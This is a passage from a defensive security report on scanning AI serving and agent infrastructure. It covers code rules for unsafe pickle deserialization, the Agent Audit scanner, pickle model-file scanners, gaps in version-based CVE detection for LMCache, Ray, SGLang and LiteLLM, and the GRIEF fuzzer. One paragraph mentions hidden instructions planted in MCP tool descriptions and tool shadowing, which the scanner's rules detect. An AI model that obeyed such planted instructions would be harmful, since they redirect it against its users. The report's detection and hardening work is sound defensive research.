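|---|---|---|---|
| The tool above | Correct report | Correct report | Correct report |
| The same tool, with spaces in `shell = True` | Missed | Correct report | Correct report |
| A comment that mentions `shell=True` | False positive | No report | No report |
| A shell call that always runs `date` | False positive | False positive | No report |
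| The tool with `shlex.quote()` around the filename | False positive | False positive | No report |

Taint analysis works best here, but only if the rule lists the right sources and sinks. Semgrep, a code scanner, has a published taint rule for pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. The rule's sinks are calls such as `pickle.loads`. Its only source is the `event` argument of a function that takes an event and a context, a form common in cloud services, so it would not report a serving engine that unpickles data from a network connection. CodeQL's *Deserialization of user-controlled data* describes a broader query, which covers any deserialization method that can build arbitrary objects.

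### Could one code rule have found ShadowMQ?

Oligo Security traced ShadowMQ to calls to ZeroMQ's `recv_pyobj()` in several engines, so a short syntax-tree rule could have matched them. In Semgrep's format, the rule might be:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: zmq-recv-pyobj
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
    message: This call unpickles data from a ZeroMQ socket.
    pattern: $SOCKET.recv_pyobj(...)
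```

`$SOCKET` stands for any expression and `...` for any arguments, so it doesn't matter what the programmers named their variables.

Many pickle rules would have missed the `recv_pyobj()` call because the word "pickle" doesn't appear in it. Astral's *suspicious-pickle-import (S403)* flags files that import pickle or a few related modules. The vLLM project uses a similar text pattern to reject imports of pickle or cloudpickle outside a short list of permitted files. Neither would report a file that only calls `recv_pyobj()`, because the pickle import is inside the ZeroMQ library.

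Rules for such hidden uses of pickle existed before ShadowMQ. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) includes one for PyTorch Distributed, which exchanges Python objects between machines during training. Semgrep's *python.lang.security.audit.conn_recv.multiprocessing-recv* covers a receive function in Python's standard library that also unpickles data automatically. A rule for `recv_pyobj()` would have been just as easy to write, but someone first had to notice that the function was dangerous. Code rules are therefore better at finding more copies of a known mistake than at finding the first one.

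Even then, the rule would miss an engine that receives raw bytes and passes them to `pickle.loads()` in a separate step. A taint rule with network messages as its source could catch this case.

A match also wouldn't prove that an attacker could reach the code. According to NVD, vLLM's ShadowMQ flaw affects only installations that split a model across several machines, and the maintainers left it unfixed partly because the fix would have been invasive. They dispute another report, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-568* (2026), which covers a vLLM function that passes received data to `pickle.loads()` and has a severity score of 9.8. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53637 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) includes the maintainers' reply that vLLM doesn't use the function as the report describes, and that the problem exists only if someone exposes these internal functions to a network.

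A code rule would flag the function in either case. The flag is still useful when a developer proposes new code, because a reviewer can ask for a safer format before anyone depends on the unsafe one. It is weaker evidence about a server that is already running.

### Agent Audit

Rules for ordinary Python code don't take into account which functions an agent can call. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe a scanner designed to do so. Released in March, Agent Audit has 57 rules and sends each file to one or more of four scanners:

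| Scanner | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Agent code | Untrusted input that reaches dangerous operations, and user text inserted into system prompts |
| Secrets | Code and other files | Keys, passwords and database addresses |
| MCP configuration | Settings files for MCP servers | Broad permissions, untrusted servers and exposed credentials |
| Privileges | Python, JavaScript and shell scripts | Unnecessary administrator rights and commands run without isolation |

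The secrets scanner uses more than 40 text patterns. To reduce false positives, it rejects matches, such as placeholders, that aren't random enough to be real keys, and marks matches from test and example files as lower confidence.

The Python scanner recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool in LangChain, CrewAI and other agent frameworks. It assigns a starting confidence of 0.90 to a suspicious operation inside a tool and 0.55 to one in an ordinary function, because a tool is more likely to receive input from a model. If the scanner finds a sanitizer, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20.

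Agent Audit then places each finding in one of four tiers: BLOCK (at least 0.92), WARN (at least 0.60), INFO (at least 0.30) or SUPPRESSED. The developers chose these thresholds by experiment. If no other adjustment applied, the line-counting tool would score as follows:

| Version of the code | Confidence | Tier | Is the flaw there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original tool | 0.90 | WARN | Yes |
| The same code in an ordinary function | 0.55 | INFO | Only if untrusted input can reach it |
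| The tool with `shlex.quote()` | 0.18 | SUPPRESSED | No |
| The tool with a check that the filename is text | 0.18 | SUPPRESSED | Yes |

The last row shows a weakness in Agent Audit's design. The tool counts `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type, as a sanitizer. Checking that a value is a whole number prevents command injection, but checking that it is text doesn't, because an attack would also be text. A better rule would depend on which type the code requires.

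The taint analysis also stops at function boundaries. If `count_lines` passes the filename to a helper function that runs the command, Agent Audit can't trace the input into the helper. It may still report the helper, because it treats function parameters as untrusted, but the finding would start at 0.55 and fall into the INFO tier. Developers often split code this way, so a team that reads only the higher tiers could overlook a serious flaw.

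### Rules for MCP configuration files

An agent's MCP configuration file lists the servers the agent may use, the command that starts each one, and often the folders and credentials each server receives. Agent Audit reads nine formats of this file, including those used by Claude Desktop, VS Code and Cursor. It parses the file's structure, so a rule can distinguish a folder that a server may access from the same path in an unrelated setting.

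Seven rules check the configuration itself for problems such as access to too much of the disk, servers from unverified sources, secrets in environment settings, missing authentication and missing isolation. Suppose an agent only needs to summarise reports, but its file server can open the entire disk. Even if the server's code is flawless, an attacker who influences the agent could get it to read private files. Limiting the server to the reports folder fixes this.

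Four more rules look for signs of a malicious server or tampering. One detects tool shadowing, in which a server offers a tool that can be mistaken for another server's. Another looks for hidden instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when it decides what to do. A third compares the configuration with an approved copy and reports changes.

Tool descriptions usually come from the server rather than the configuration file, so Agent Audit has a separate command that connects to a server and lists its tools without calling them. The command connects through standard input and output, a method in which the client normally starts the server program. The server's code can therefore run even if nobody calls a tool, so it is safer to inspect an unfamiliar server on an isolated machine.

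### How well did Agent Audit do?

Zhang and colleagues compared Agent Audit with Semgrep and Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes in Python. They used 22 samples with 42 flaws that experts had marked. Some samples reproduced published flaws, such as a LangChain calculator that ran the model's output as code, and others were based on patterns found in working agents.

| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
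|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Flaws missed | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| False positives | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported recall | 95.2% | 23.8% | 29.7% |
| Precision | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |

The same researchers built Agent Audit and the benchmark, so the benchmark's flaws may match Agent Audit's rules unusually well. Ten of the 42 flaws were in MCP configuration, which Semgrep's rules did not cover, and 12 were exposed credentials, of which Semgrep found one. If those groups don't overlap, Semgrep found 9 of the other 20 flaws and Agent Audit found 19. That is about twice as many, whereas the paper reports a fourfold advantage across all 42.

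The results reported for Bandit are inconsistent. It found 11 flaws and missed 26, so its recall is reported out of 37 flaws (29.7%) rather than all 42 (26.2%). The researchers may have left out five flaws in files that Bandit could not read, but then they should presumably have left out all ten in MCP configuration. The paper also credits Bandit with finding one flaw that neither of the other scanners found. That flaw would have to be one of the two that Agent Audit missed, but both were in a sample of TypeScript and Markdown, and Bandit reads only Python.

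All six of Agent Audit's false positives were safe settings flagged by its MCP configuration rules. It also found all ten MCP flaws, so its precision was about 63% (10 of 16) on configuration and 100% on everything else. Configuration rules are harder to get right because a broad permission that is a mistake at one company may be deliberate at another.

Precision can also be much lower on real projects than on a small benchmark. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) ran Semgrep on 100 real MCP servers and could reproduce only 27 of the 141 flaws it reported, or 19%. Semgrep had no false positives in the Agent Audit test. Many of the other reports concerned dangerous functions that an attacker could not reach or whose input the program restricted. The true share may be somewhat higher than 19%, because the researchers counted a report as unconfirmed if they lacked a login or service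 needed to test it. They did not test Agent Audit, so its precision on real servers is unknown.

Agent Audit is fast enough to check every change to a project. It scanned 22,009 lines, apparently its own source code, in 0.87 seconds, while Semgrep took 5.94 seconds.

### Scanning model files for dangerous operations

A scanner can examine a pickle file much as it would source code, because a pickle is a list of instructions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle can only refer to a function by name and can't contain its code. The scanner can therefore read the names without loading the file and compare them with a list of function names.

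Some scanners report any file that uses a function on a forbidden list, so they can miss an attack that uses a function not on the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that such a list can never be complete. SGLang's pickle filter had the same weakness. Trail of Bits designed Fickling to use a list of permitted functions instead and report everything else, so an omission usually causes a false alarm.

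*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. ModelScan, which uses a forbidden list, missed 9 malicious models and flagged 16 benign ones. PyTorch's restricted loader, which refuses any function not on its permitted list, blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 benign ones. The paper's own tool, also called PickleBall, reads the source code of each machine-learning library to work out which functions its models need. With the resulting permitted lists, it also blocked every malicious model, but only 51 benign ones.

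Blocking a benign model weakens security if it leads people to turn the protection off. Kellas and colleagues found that the developers of Flair, a language-processing library, had explicitly disabled PyTorch's restricted loader so that Flair's models would work.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested three scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The last two columns count only files that the scanner could process:

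| Scanner | Type of list | Files processed | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |

The benchmark included seven malicious files that none of the three scanners could process, so PickleScan's 0% is less impressive than it looks. Users should treat a failed scan as a warning rather than a clean result.

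Fickling flagged nearly every benign file because its default list permits only a few basic functions, while most models need functions from machine-learning libraries. Its detection of malicious files differed widely between two studies. Qin and colleagues included 83 of the 84 malicious files from the PickleBall study in their test, and Fickling missed only one of the malicious files it could process. Ali and Case (2026) ran it on all 84 in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* and reported that it detected two. They attribute the misses to its failure to read PyTorch's archive format. The teams may have used different versions or settings, so an organisation should test its own Fickling setup on known files before relying on it.

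Ali and Case also measured how scanners perform on models that people have uploaded to Hugging Face. They scanned 105,000 models added between March and May 2026 with a tool that loads each model and monitors its behaviour, and confirmed that 41 were malicious. ModelScan detected 12 of the 41 (29%) and PickleScan detected 23 (56%). Both had gaps in their lists of forbidden functions and could not read some file formats. One of the 41 models gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It had been downloaded 108 times in three days without any of Hugging Face's scanners detecting it.

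These percentages don't measure how many malicious models the scanners miss overall, because Ali and Case's tool had selected the 41. To look for malicious models their tool had missed, they ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models. Those scanners flagged 565, of which 8 were malicious. Their tool had missed 3 of the 8.

Malicious models are so rare that even a modest false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Some functions also have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, models from the popular YOLO image-recognition family are rebuilt using `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use `getattr` too, so a scanner that checks only function names must either flag the benign models or miss some attacks.

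Users can avoid the problem by choosing formats that can't run code, such as Safetensors, which stores only weights. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. Kellas and colleagues had found them in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but that figure included older repositories, which are more likely to use pickle.

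A scanner that checks only pickle instructions would also miss code in a GGUF file's chat template, as in SGLang's CVE-2026-5760. Finding that code requires a separate rule for the template language.

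## When does a scanner miss a flaw that is already published?

A remote scanner can miss a published flaw even if its database has a rule for it. To report the flaw, the scanner has to reach the service, recognise the program, read its version and compare that version with the correct range of affected versions. Some flaws also depend on an option whose setting can't be determined from the version. Operators can usually fix a failure at any of these steps, but each fix requires access, staff time or both.

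### The scanner never contacts the vulnerable service

LMCache stores intermediate results from an engine such as vLLM so that the engine can reuse them. It can run inside the engine or, in multiprocess mode, as a separate server that several workers share. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in the separate server, CVE-2026-105192, which has a severity score of 9.8. The Hacker News reports that workers reach this server through a ZeroMQ socket with no login, and that the server unpickles one type of message while still reading it. Anyone who can connect can therefore run code with LMCache's privileges, which are root in the project's official container images.

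A scanner that identifies programs from web pages can't find this socket, because ZeroMQ doesn't use HTTP. The scanner would contact vLLM's web interface on a different port, correctly identify vLLM and look up only the rules for vLLM, not those for LMCache. However, version 0.5.5 started an administrative web server on every network interface, so a fingerprint for that server could have revealed LMCache indirectly.

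A port scan only partly solves this problem. The socket's default port is 5555, which Android's debugging tool also uses, and a test for ZeroMQ can't identify the program behind the port.

A software inventory, which lists the packages installed on each machine, works better. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) gives the affected range, which makes this predicate:

`version >= "0.3.9" && version < "0.5.6"`

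The inventory would also flag copies that run inside a single vLLM process, which don't open the socket, and servers that listen only on localhost, which is the default. To separate these from the exposed servers, the operator has to check the address in the start command or the Kubernetes file (Kubernetes runs containers across many machines). LMCache's example Kubernetes file made the server listen on every interface, so a team that copied it probably has an exposed server. The main difficulty with an inventory is keeping it current, because containers start and stop all the time and staff install programs without telling anyone.

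No fixed version existed on 7 October, but by 16 October operators could install 0.5.6, which replaces pickle with a data-only format. The release candidates for 0.5.6 still have the flaw. AI-Infra-Guard would miss the flaw in them if it removed the release-candidate ending before comparing versions, because it would treat them as the fixed 0.5.6.

LMCache had not published an advisory when JFrog disclosed the flaw. OffSeq dates the GitHub advisory to 16 October, so a rule writer who watched only GitHub could have started nine days late. For the earlier LMDeploy flaw, the project's own repository was the fastest source, so rule writers need to follow both project repositories and security companies' disclosures.

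### A proxy or a new name hides the program

A proxy can remove the headers, titles and paths that fingerprints rely on. Many proxies also serve several programs from one IP address and use the domain name in each request to select the program. A scanner that has only the IP address may then get a default page and never reach the AI program.

The proxy can also be part of the flaw. GPUStack, a program that manages GPUs and runs models on them, has a flaw that CISA lists as exploited. According to Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026), a reverse proxy (one that receives requests on a server's behalf) on the same machine as GPUStack gives anyone administrator access. This is probably because GPUStack trusts requests from its own machine, and the proxy makes outside requests look local. The proxy that makes the server vulnerable can therefore also hide it from a scanner. Version 2.2.2 fixes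 the flaw, but operators also need to revoke any API keys that intruders created and replace the cloud credentials.

The easiest remedy is to give the scanner a list of the company's domain names. If the proxy still hides the program, the operator can scan from behind the proxy, but that requires a scanner inside each part of the network and firewall exceptions that an intruder could misuse.

Forks cause a similar problem. A fork is a copy of a project that other people develop separately, often under a new name and with new version numbers. Oligo Security found files that had been copied between serving engines, along with their flaws. AI-Infra-Guard looks up rules by a program's exact name, so a rule for vLLM would not apply to a fork called something else. A source-code rule for the mistake itself can find it whatever the program is called, if the company has the code and someone has time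 to review the matches.

### The server does not reveal its version

It is hard to say how often scanners fail to read a version. Only 2.34% of the Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues sampled responded to the version request, but that figure probably reflects the study's method more than servers hiding their versions. A more useful survey would first confirm each server's identity, then separately count refusals, errors and replies that lack a version.

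Some operators hide the version on purpose to make attacks harder. They can keep this protection by setting the proxy to forward version requests only from the scanner's address. This takes one proxy rule per program and doesn't require a password.

A login-based scan is more thorough because the scanner logs in to the machine and reads the versions of the installed packages, rather than relying on what the program reveals over the network. But the scanner then holds credentials for every machine it checks, and an intruder who takes over the scanner may be able to use them. A read-only account limits the damage, but it can still read settings files that contain keys.

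### The version is readable but misleading

Developers often backport a fix, which means adding it to older release lines so that users don't have to move to the newest one. On 27 October, LiteLLM published a fix for a critical flaw as versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5. LiteLLM (2026) says the flaw let a stranger become an administrator, but only on gateways with an enterprise licence.

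A predicate with one upper bound can't describe four fixed versions:

| Predicate | 1.103.10 (fixed) | 1.104.2 (flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| `version < "1.103.10"` | No match | No match, a false negative |
| `version < "1.106.5"` | Match, a false positive | Match |
| A separate range for each release line | No match | Match |

The third predicate is correct for both gateways, but its author has to track every release line that receives the fix. None of the predicates can show whether a gateway has an enterprise licence, so a correct comparison can still produce a false positive.

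**Private builds.** LiteLLM finished the fix on 6 October and gave it to enterprise customers through a private package registry, three weeks before the public release. It reasoned that attackers can use AI to find the flaw by comparing a patched version with the previous one. If a private build had the same version number as an unpatched public release, a scanner could not distinguish them and would report false positives for customers who updated early.

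LiteLLM plans to make the private registry permanent, so this problem could recur. Operators can check a private build by comparing its checksum, a short value computed from the file, with the supplier's list, but only if the supplier publishes one.

A scanner can miss a published flaw when its rule is based on an incomplete fix. The original fix for CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in vLLM, turned off prompt embeds by default but left the faulty code in place. Prompt embeds let a caller send a prompt as numbers instead of text. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) explains that servers with the feature on remained vulnerable, and lists 0.13.0 as the version that fixes the flaw. Until somebody corrected the range of affected versions, a rule based on the earlier fix would have missed those servers. Rule writers have to recheck old rules to catch such corrections, which leaves less time for writing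 new ones.

A version range can also be too narrow because nobody has tested later versions. NVD's *CVE-2026-10813* describes a weak-hash flaw in LMCache "up to 0.4.6". Rapid7's *CVE-2026-10813* extends the range to 0.5.4 and quotes a project contributor who confirmed the faulty function was still there. A rule with the narrower range would miss every version from 0.4.7 to 0.5.4. The practical harm is small here because an attacker needs local access and the flaw is hard to exploit.

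**Bundled libraries.** Chainguard's *CGA-c697-gf75-m4jf* describes a container image for LMCache that held two copies of aiohttp, a Python library for web requests. The main copy had the fix for CVE-2026-54279, but the Ray package contained an unfixed copy, which one of Ray's helper processes loaded first. A remote scanner would detect neither copy. An inventory of only top-level packages would list the fixed copy and miss the flaw.

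To find the second copy, a scanner has to scan every file in the image, which takes longer. Even then, the operator may not be able to act on the result immediately. Chainguard initially had to wait for a Ray release with the corrected library, and now lists its image as fixed in 0.5.3-r0.

### The flaw depends on an option

A logit processor changes the scores a model gives to possible next words, for example to prevent it from using a particular word. If an operator switches on SGLang's `--enable-custom-logit-processor` option, callers can send their own logit processor as a Python function. The server rebuilds the function with dill, an extension of pickle, and a malicious function can run code on the server without the attacker logging in. This vulnerability is CVE-2026-7304, with a severity score of 9.8.

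Sources disagree about whether that option is enough. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) says that this flaw and two others all require SGLang's multimodal generation mode. *Three RCEs in SGLang*, by Antiproof, the company that found the flaws, says that only the other two require it.

Antiproof's account is more convincing. It dates the two multimodal flaws to version 0.5.5 but CVE-2026-7304 to the much older 0.4.1.post7, which suggests the flaw predates the multimodal code. A scanner that ignored servers without multimodal generation could therefore miss the flaw on ordinary text servers with the option on.

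The published version ranges differ even more:

| Source | Affected versions | 0.5.9 | 0.5.10 | 0.5.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) | "5.10" | No match | No match | No match |
| Shodan's *CVE-2026-7304* | 0.5.10 | No match | Match | No match |
| OSV's *PYSEC-2026-535* (2026) | 0.4.1.post7 to 0.5.12 | Match | Match | No match |
| Antiproof | 0.4.1.post7 and later | Match | Match | Match |

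MITRE's "5.10" is apparently a typo for 0.5.10. A rule that used it as an upper bound would match every SGLang version so far, including 1.0.0. OSV's range is the most useful for older versions, but it gives a last affected version instead of a fixed one, so it is weak evidence that 0.5.13 is safe. Neither CERT/CC nor Antiproof knew of a patch when they published. Operators who don't need the option should turn it off whatever version they run.

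A version rule can't detect whether the option is on, as with llama.cpp's RPC server. The option is off by default, so most of the reports could be false positives. But Antiproof notes that SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving the DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4 models, so a team that runs either model on SGLang should check those servers first.

The remedy is a configuration check. SGLang's documentation shows an example reply from `/server_info` that includes `enable_custom_logit_processor`, set to false. The reply also includes `enable_lmcache`, so a scanner could discover from it that SGLang works with LMCache. Some versions leak API keys in this reply. A scanner can avoid collecting them by reading the start command on the machine instead, but this requires a login.

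The Hacker News also describes CVE-2026-105756, a vLLM flaw that lets a malformed request crash the engine, but only if vLLM is set to use the connector for the multiprocess mode of LMCache, a separate program. Version 0.30.0 fixes it.

### The maintainers dispute the flaw

Ray, which spreads work over many machines, accepts users' programs through its Jobs API. For years the API had no login. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, researchers at Bishop Fox discovered the problem in August 2023, and attackers have exploited it since that September. The CVE record appeared on 28 November, with a severity score of 9.8.

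Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputes that this is a vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) records the company's position that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVEs* summarises Anyscale's argument that the missing login is a design decision because Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster. The company fixed four other flaws that researchers reported at the same time. It also accepted that a login would be useful as an extra layer of defence and planned to add one.

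Anyscale's argument is partly convincing, because Ray is meant to run submitted code. A login would only separate users from strangers, and a firewall can do that too. The researchers reply that many operators don't have such a firewall. TechTarget reports that Oligo Security found attackers widely exploiting the problem, which it named ShadowRay. Oligo also warned that the attackers could reach sensitive data and hijack computing power, according to TechTarget.

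Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* reports that attackers also used the flaw to build a self-spreading botnet (a network of hijacked machines). The attacks are better evidence of the danger than either of two counts of exposed systems. The same entry puts the number of exposed Ray servers above 230,000 but doesn't explain how they were counted. Hou and colleagues found only 365 services in 2025, but they searched for Ray Serve, a component of Ray that uses its own port.

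The two sides agree that an exposed Ray cluster lets strangers run code, but they disagree about who should prevent it. If Ray works as designed, an exposed cluster is a misconfiguration, and a scanner should test for the exposure directly. If it is treated as an ordinary software flaw, the scanner gets a rule that checks Ray's version, which works badly because the databases list different versions.

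INCIBE's *CVE-2023-48022* lists only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. Positive Technologies gives the range between them, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-48022* adds versions before 2.52.0 without token authentication. Ray 2.52.0 introduced that option, which requires callers to present a secret token. These are the results for five Ray servers that strangers can reach:

| Ray server | Can strangers run code? | INCIBE's list | Positive Technologies' range | SentinelOne's list |
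|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7.0 | Yes | Missed | Reported | Reported |
| 2.8.0 | Yes | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| 2.40.0 | Yes | Missed | Missed | Reported |
| 2.52.0, token off | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 2.52.0, token on | No | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The security company VulnCheck tried to cover the fourth server with a second CVE, which reported that Ray 2.52.0 leaves token authentication off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* shows that the record lasted from 26 November to 2 December 2025. VulnCheck withdrew it under the CVE Program's dispute policy because the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model. NVD leaves rejected records out of its search results by default, so a rule writer is unlikely to find this one.

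The dispute can also cause a scanner to miss the original flaw. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) has a field that marks the record as disputed, which a scanner could use to filter out doubtful reports. That filter would save time on many minor disputes but hide this flaw, which attackers have exploited for years.

A scanner can avoid all of these difficulties by testing the cluster directly, with the owner's permission, by requesting the list of jobs without a token. If Ray returns the list, the cluster is open, whatever its version. The test changes nothing, but the scanner needs network access to Ray, and the list may contain confidential details of the company's work.

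Operators should restrict Ray to a trusted network and, on 2.52.0 or later, set RAY_AUTH_MODE to "token". According to VulnCheck's withdrawn record, Anyscale planned to make token authentication the default in a later release. OSV's record, last changed in August 2026, still lists it as optional, so setting it explicitly is safer.

### Ten servers, scanned four ways

Suppose a company runs ten AI servers and wants to know how many have a published flaw. To keep the arithmetic simple, the company checks each server for only one flaw. Its scanner has a correct version rule for every flaw except Ray's, for which it uses INCIBE's list. The scanner also reports a flaw when it recognises the program but can't read the version.

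| | Server | Flaw checked | Is it there? | Remote scanner's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ollama 0.16.0 | CVE-2026-7482 | Yes | Version-based |
| 2 | Ollama 0.17.1 | CVE-2026-7482 | No | None |
| 3 | SGLang 0.5.10, custom logit processor on | CVE-2026-7304 | Yes | Version-based |
| 4 | SGLang 0.5.10, custom logit processor off | CVE-2026-7304 | No | Version-based |
| 5 | LiteLLM 1.82.0, version hidden | CVE-2026-42208 | Yes | Inferred |
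| 6 | LiteLLM 1.83.10, version hidden | CVE-2026-42208 | No | Inferred |
| 7 | vLLM 0.14.1, version hidden | CVE-2026-22778 | No | Inferred |
| 8 | LMCache 0.5.5, open to the company network | CVE-2026-105192 | Yes | None |
| 9 | Ray 2.40.0, open to the company network | CVE-2023-48022 | Yes | None |
| 10 | Langflow 1.2.0, with a new title and icon | CVE-2025-3248 | Yes | None |

Six servers have the flaw. If the company ignores inferred findings, the remote scan reports servers 1, 3 and 4. Two of those three reports are correct, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. The scan has found two of the six flawed servers, so recall is 2/6, or 33%. The company could also include the inferred findings, log in to read the versions, or log in and check the settings as well:

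| Method | Reports | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote scan without inferred findings | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 67% | 33% |
| Remote scan with inferred findings | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Login-based scan | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 83% | 83% |
| Login-based scan with configuration checks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Inferred findings reveal one more flawed server, number 5, but add two false alarms. They can't help with servers 8 and 10, where the scanner doesn't recognise LMCache or Langflow, or with server 9, where the scanner can read Ray's version but that version isn't on the list.

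The login-based scan reads every version, which resolves the uncertainty about servers 5, 6 and 7 and reveals servers 8 and 10. It still wrongly reports server 4, where the SGLang option is off, and misses Ray. The configuration checks correct both errors by reading that option and Ray's token setting.

The perfect score in the last row depends on the example's setup, in which the company knew about all ten servers and had a suitable check for each flaw. Scans would still miss an eleventh server that nobody had listed, and a backported fix or a second copy of a library could still cause the login-based scan to give a wrong result. With only six flawed servers, each one changes recall by 17 percentage points, so the figures illustrate the method and don't predict results for a real fleet.

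Configuration checks take the most work to maintain of these remedies, because someone has to write one for each option and update it when developers rename or move the option. A company with little time could write them first for programs that strangers can reach and for options that let callers run code. For the remaining servers, an accurate list of programs and versions would alone remove most of the errors in this example.

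## Which flaws cannot be written as rules, and what finds them?

A scanner with full access to every server can still report only the flaws that its rules describe. Rule writers can't describe a flaw that nobody has told them about. Other flaws have no fixed pattern for a rule to match, because they appear only when requests arrive in a certain order or a conversation develops in a certain way.

### Flaws that nobody has published

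AI systems now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic also runs its own searches of open-source code and keeps a public ledger of the results. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports how VulnCheck sorted the ledger's 7,349 entries in November:

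| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The ledger covers only part of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found by then. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), that total grew by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

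The ledger probably understates the fixes. The accompanying dashboard shows a higher count of 629 patched flaws (Anthropic, 2026), perhaps because some patched flaws stay listed as "reported" until their details become public. Even 629 is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings, whereas VulnCheck treats the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first.

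Checking the findings takes longer than producing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Outside security firms have confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without this review. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, received 45 reports and assessed 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. One project can't establish the overall error rate, but it shows that maintainers spend some time rejecting reports instead of fixing flaws.

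A rule database can't include these flaws before disclosure, because a version rule needs at least a program's name and its affected versions. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainers, the ledger shows only a date and a hash, which is computed from the finding's details but doesn't reveal them. The ledger then adds the status and severity, and it names the project and the type of flaw only after the disclosure window, the time allowed for a fix, closes. This secrecy is deliberate, because a rule that named the program would also show attackers where to look.

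Some of these flaws may never get a rule. Anthropic notes that maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory, which leaves rule writers with nothing to base a rule on. Operators get these fixes if they install every update, but not if they update only when a scanner reports a problem.

None of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November was in a serving engine or agent platform. Several were in software that AI servers commonly depend on, such as Linux and the web server nginx.

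### Flaws that appear only when requests overlap

A serving engine groups requests from many users into batches, reuses cached results for prompts that begin the same way, and switches between LoRA adapters. A mistake in any of these steps can let one user's request affect another's, even if both requests are valid.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer built to find such mistakes in vLLM and SGLang. A fuzzer generates many varied inputs, runs a program on them and watches for failures. GRIEF sends valid requests and varies how they overlap, whereas fuzzers often send malformed data.

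Each input is a trace, a timed list of events in which clients send requests, cancel them, disconnect or wait. GRIEF creates new traces by shifting the times of events, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces. For example, it can join a part that fills the cache to one that puts it under pressure. It keeps the traces that cause unusual behaviour or heavy load and varies them further.

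After each trace, GRIEF checks for visible problems, such as timeouts, corrupted answers, long delays or memory still in use after the requests end. It can also follow the engine's record of its cache to detect errors such as one adapter using another's results. This can reveal a mistake before any answer goes wrong. GRIEF reports a cache problem only if it recurs in at least two thirds of repeat runs.

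A changed answer is not enough to prove a flaw, because small rounding differences can also change a model's words. GRIEF therefore replays the trace with random word choice turned off and records how probable the model considered each token (a word or part of a word). It finds the first token at which the original and replayed answers differ. It dismisses the difference if the original token is among the replay's most likely candidates and

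`ln(p_replay) − ln(p_original) < ε`

Here `p_replay` and `p_original` are the probabilities that the replay gives to its own token and to the original one, and `ε` is a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.48, their natural logarithms differ by 0.04, and GRIEF dismisses the mismatch as a near-tie. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.001, the logarithms differ by 6.9. The model would hardly ever choose the original token in a clean run, so something in the engine probably changed the answer.

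### What GRIEF found

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine, using a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10, and two have CVE numbers. Their summary table adds up to only 13:

| Kind of failure | Potential | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers or poor separation between users | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdowns | 4 | 2 |
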